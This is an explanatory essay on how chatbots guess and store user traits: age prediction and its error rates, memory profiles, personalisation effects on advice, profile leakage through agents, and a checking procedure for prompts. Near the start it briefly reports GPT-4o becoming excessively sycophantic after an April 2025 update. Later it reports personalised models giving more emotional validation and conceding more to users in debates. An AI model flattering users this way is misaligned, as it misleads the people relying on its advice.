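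Neither kind of document guarantees how a model will behave. Cornelißen quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) gives an example from April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic even though the Spec already discouraged this. An operator who relies on one of these rules should test whether the model follows it.

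### Guessing a user's age

A developer may decide that the model has to estimate some traits. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17. Applying them requires identifying those users, and teenagers who want the adult version have a reason to lie if asked their age, so ChatGPT uses age prediction. This is a clear case of profiling by design, because the company estimates a personal trait in order to treat people differently.

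A system that predicts users' ages can mistake an adult for a teenager. The adult may then lose access to information they are entitled to, and may not know why the answers have become more cautious. A teenager mistaken for an adult doesn't get the protections meant for teenagers.

Even a fairly accurate system can misjudge many adults, because most users are adults. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 users are teenagers, and that the system correctly identifies 90% of teenagers and 90% of adults. It would then mistake 90 of the 900 adults for teenagers.

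| | Treated as a teenager | Treated as an adult |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 90 | 10 |
| Adults | 90 | 810 |

Half of the people who get the teenage version are adults. Making the system more reluctant to classify people as teenagers would reduce that number, but it would also miss more teenagers. Let p be the probability that a user is a teenager, M the harm of missing a teenager and F the harm of restricting an adult. Restricting the user does less expected harm when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or

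p > F / (F + M)

If failing to restrict a teenager is nine times as bad as restricting an adult, the service should restrict any user who is more than 10% likely to be a teenager. That includes a user who is 85% likely to be an adult.

That may be reasonable for a request about extreme dieting but absurd for one about tax. The harms differ between topics, so a single threshold for a whole account will be too strict for some questions and too lax for others. Restrictions can also harm the teenagers they are meant to protect, such as by withholding information about sexual health. A service could reduce these problems by changing only the answers for which age matters. In Yousefi and colleagues' study, age mattered for prescription medicines for quitting smoking, but a teenager still needed to hear about withdrawal symptoms.

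User complaints are poor evidence of how often the system misjudges age. Adults who lose access have a reason to complain, while teenagers who get the adult version usually don't, so a company that adjusted the system in response to complaints would gradually miss more teenagers. To measure errors, the company needs to test the system on people whose ages it has verified. That sample should include adults who write in simple or non-native English, since a system that uses writing style might mistake them for children more often. Letting adults prove their age would correct some mistakes, but they might have to share more personal information than their original question required.

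### What a stored profile gets right and wrong

A chatbot with memory has more evidence about its users than one message provides, and they don't have to introduce themselves each time. But it can misinterpret that evidence, and a mistake in a stored profile can affect every later chat.

*PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models work out people's preferences from earlier conversations. Its 1,000 simulated users mostly revealed their preferences in passing, for example by asking for help with an e-mail that mentioned what they like to eat. Six OpenAI models, including GPT-5-Chat, then answered new questions from these users. In the multiple-choice version, all four options were reasonable but only one suited the user, so guessing would score 25%.

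| Kind of preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fits a stereotype of the user's group | 48.9% |
| Neutral | 41.6% |
| Goes against the stereotype | 33.0% |

The models seem to have relied partly on stereotypes about what a group likes, even when a user's own history contradicted them. Compared with neutral preferences, accuracy was 7.3 points higher for preferences that fitted the stereotype and 8.6 points lower for those that didn't. If stereotypes caused both differences, relying on them would raise average accuracy only if preferences that fit outnumbered those that don't by more than about six to five. This ratio is very rough, because the margins of error are 3 to 6 points. Even if average accuracy did rise, the models would serve people with unusual tastes for their group less well, much as a plain default answer serves clinicians less well.

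The models also confused users' preferences with those of people the users mentioned. Their accuracy at telling the two apart was only 17.5%, though it varied widely. An assistant could, for example, stop suggesting meat to someone who once asked for recipes for a vegetarian sister.

A larger memory wouldn't necessarily help. Removing irrelevant conversations and cutting the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 did not significantly improve accuracy. The hard part was apparently interpreting the clues, and training helped with that. A much smaller model trained to keep written notes of about 2,000 tokens on each user scored 55.2% on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 45.6% for GPT-5-Chat. People can also read and correct these notes, which makes them easier to check than a profile that exists only in a model's activations and needs a dashboard like TalkTuner to display it.

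These figures come from models released in 2025, so current models may do better. The users were also artificial. GPT-5 wrote and checked the conversations, so a "stereotypical" preference here is one that GPT-5 associates with a group. Real users' preferences may be easier or harder to infer.

### How a profile changes advice

An accurate profile could still make advice worse by giving the model more ways to please the user. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models the same questions with and without a description of the user's background and personality. Another model compared the two answers. The table shows how often it rated the answer written with the description higher on each quality, so 50% means no difference.

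| Task | Emotional validation | Hedging | Acceptance of the user's framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 65.8% | 70.0% | 26.8% |
| Judging a conflict | 63.8% | 68.3% | 50.9% |

When given a description of the user, the models were warmer and less direct on both tasks. When they gave personal advice, they were also more likely to challenge the user's view of the problem. Kelley and Riedl regard this as greater independence. But they assigned the descriptions at random, so the traits had no connection to the people who wrote the questions. A model can also challenge someone's view of a problem by blaming the problem on their personality, which isn't necessarily better advice.

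In debates, the effect went the other way, and the models were more open to the user's position in 70.4% of comparisons. Replacing the description with neutral text removed this effect in the one model tested, so the longer prompt wasn't the cause. Age, gender and similar facts were enough to produce it. On factual questions, a description did not consistently make models more likely to give in when challenged.

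The researchers also had one model defend its position for ten rounds. Giving it information about its opponent did not make it give up its position significantly more often. It did give up more often when the opponent argued from personal experience, but in that test the arguments had changed as well, so the result is weak evidence about stored profiles.

*Tailored to you*, the study of stated traits mentioned earlier, measured how personalisation affects people. For five days, 992 participants talked to a chatbot about relationships. One version remembered earlier sessions, another had a profile of the participant from a survey, and a third had neither. Participants noticed the personalisation, but it made no significant difference to how close they felt to the chatbot, how useful they found it or how many of its impossible suggestions they accepted.

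After the first session, people were less willing to take advice from either personalised version than from the ordinary one, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. *Tailored to you* suggests that a chatbot that seems to know someone too early may feel intrusive. But the version with a memory had nothing to remember yet, so it differed from the ordinary one only in its instructions to personalise. Those instructions may explain the drop. Willingness to take advice then rose in all three groups, fastest in the one with survey profiles.

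Memory may also encourage people to reveal more. The number of personal details participants shared rose by about 0.25 per session with the version that had a memory and by 0.16 with the ordinary version, although people did not report having more intimate conversations. This result was exploratory, but it matters for privacy because a profile will keep growing if having it leads people to say more about themselves.

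### Who else can learn what is in the profile

An agent that writes messages or makes bookings can reveal its user's profile through its choices. If a caterer asks an agent to choose a menu and the agent rejects every meat dish, the caterer can guess that the user is vegetarian.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, tested how much an outsider could learn in this way without seeing stored records. Their method scored 0.619 on a scale from 0 to 1 for recovering what the agent knew about the user, compared with 0.100 for the best earlier method. It scored 0.500 on three commercial memory services, although the users were artificial and the test covered only information the services had kept. Filtering the agent's responses left much of the information exposed. Stronger controls protected more of it but made the agent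 less useful to its user.

Operators therefore can't keep a profile private just by hiding the file. They also have to limit what the agent stores or what it uses when dealing with other people. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI's Spec addresses use by stating that a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". In one example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and it must not reveal this in a message to her colleagues.

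That case is easy, because the message doesn't need the information. A harder case would be a woman who mentioned a pregnancy five months ago and now asks for a marathon training plan. Ignoring the pregnancy could be dangerous if she is still pregnant, but if she has lost the baby, a plan adapted to pregnancy would be painful to read. Even a direct question could hurt. The model could instead ask whether the plan should take anything about her health into account, which lets her decide what to mention.

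OpenAI also expects models to give complete and accurate answers when asked how they used context. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalisation. They can't reliably settle this by asking the model, because models' descriptions of their own assumptions are too unreliable. Comparing the answer with one from a chat without access to memory is a better test.

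### Stating the reader and checking the result

A user who knows who will read the answer can prevent most of the guessing. The procedure below takes a few minutes, so it is best used for answers that someone will act on.

1. Name the reader, the purpose and what the reader already knows. Add the country or the reader's age if the right answer depends on it.
2. List anything the answer must include even if it makes the text longer or harder.
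3. Send the request in a new chat with memory and custom instructions turned off.
4. Send it again without the description of the reader, and compare the two answers.
5. Check the important facts, then have someone like the intended reader explain what they would do next.

For the fever question, the request might be:

> What causes a fever, and when is it serious? The reader is the parent of a healthy two-year-old in England and is deciding tonight whether to call a doctor. They have a thermometer but no medical training. Include the warning signs, even if that makes the answer longer.

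The prompt "Explain fever to a parent" leaves the model to guess the child's age and the parent's reason for asking, and both affect the advice. Stating the reason also gives the model some of the guidance that people often expect from a label such as "beginner". A parent who has to make a decision tonight needs the warning signs before the biology, however much they know.

In the fourth step, the two answers should differ in ways that suit the parent. If only the vocabulary has changed, the model may have treated the description as a request for simpler words. If the second answer contains a warning that the first lacks, the description has led the model to leave out something the parent needs, and the user should add that warning to the list of required content. Answers vary by chance, so any important difference is worth checking with a few more chats.

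Operators can follow the same steps when they write a system prompt, but they also have to test it with users the product wasn't built for, such as a worried parent using a tool for nurses. They should repeat the tests whenever the developer updates the model, because the new version may make different assumptions with the same prompt.
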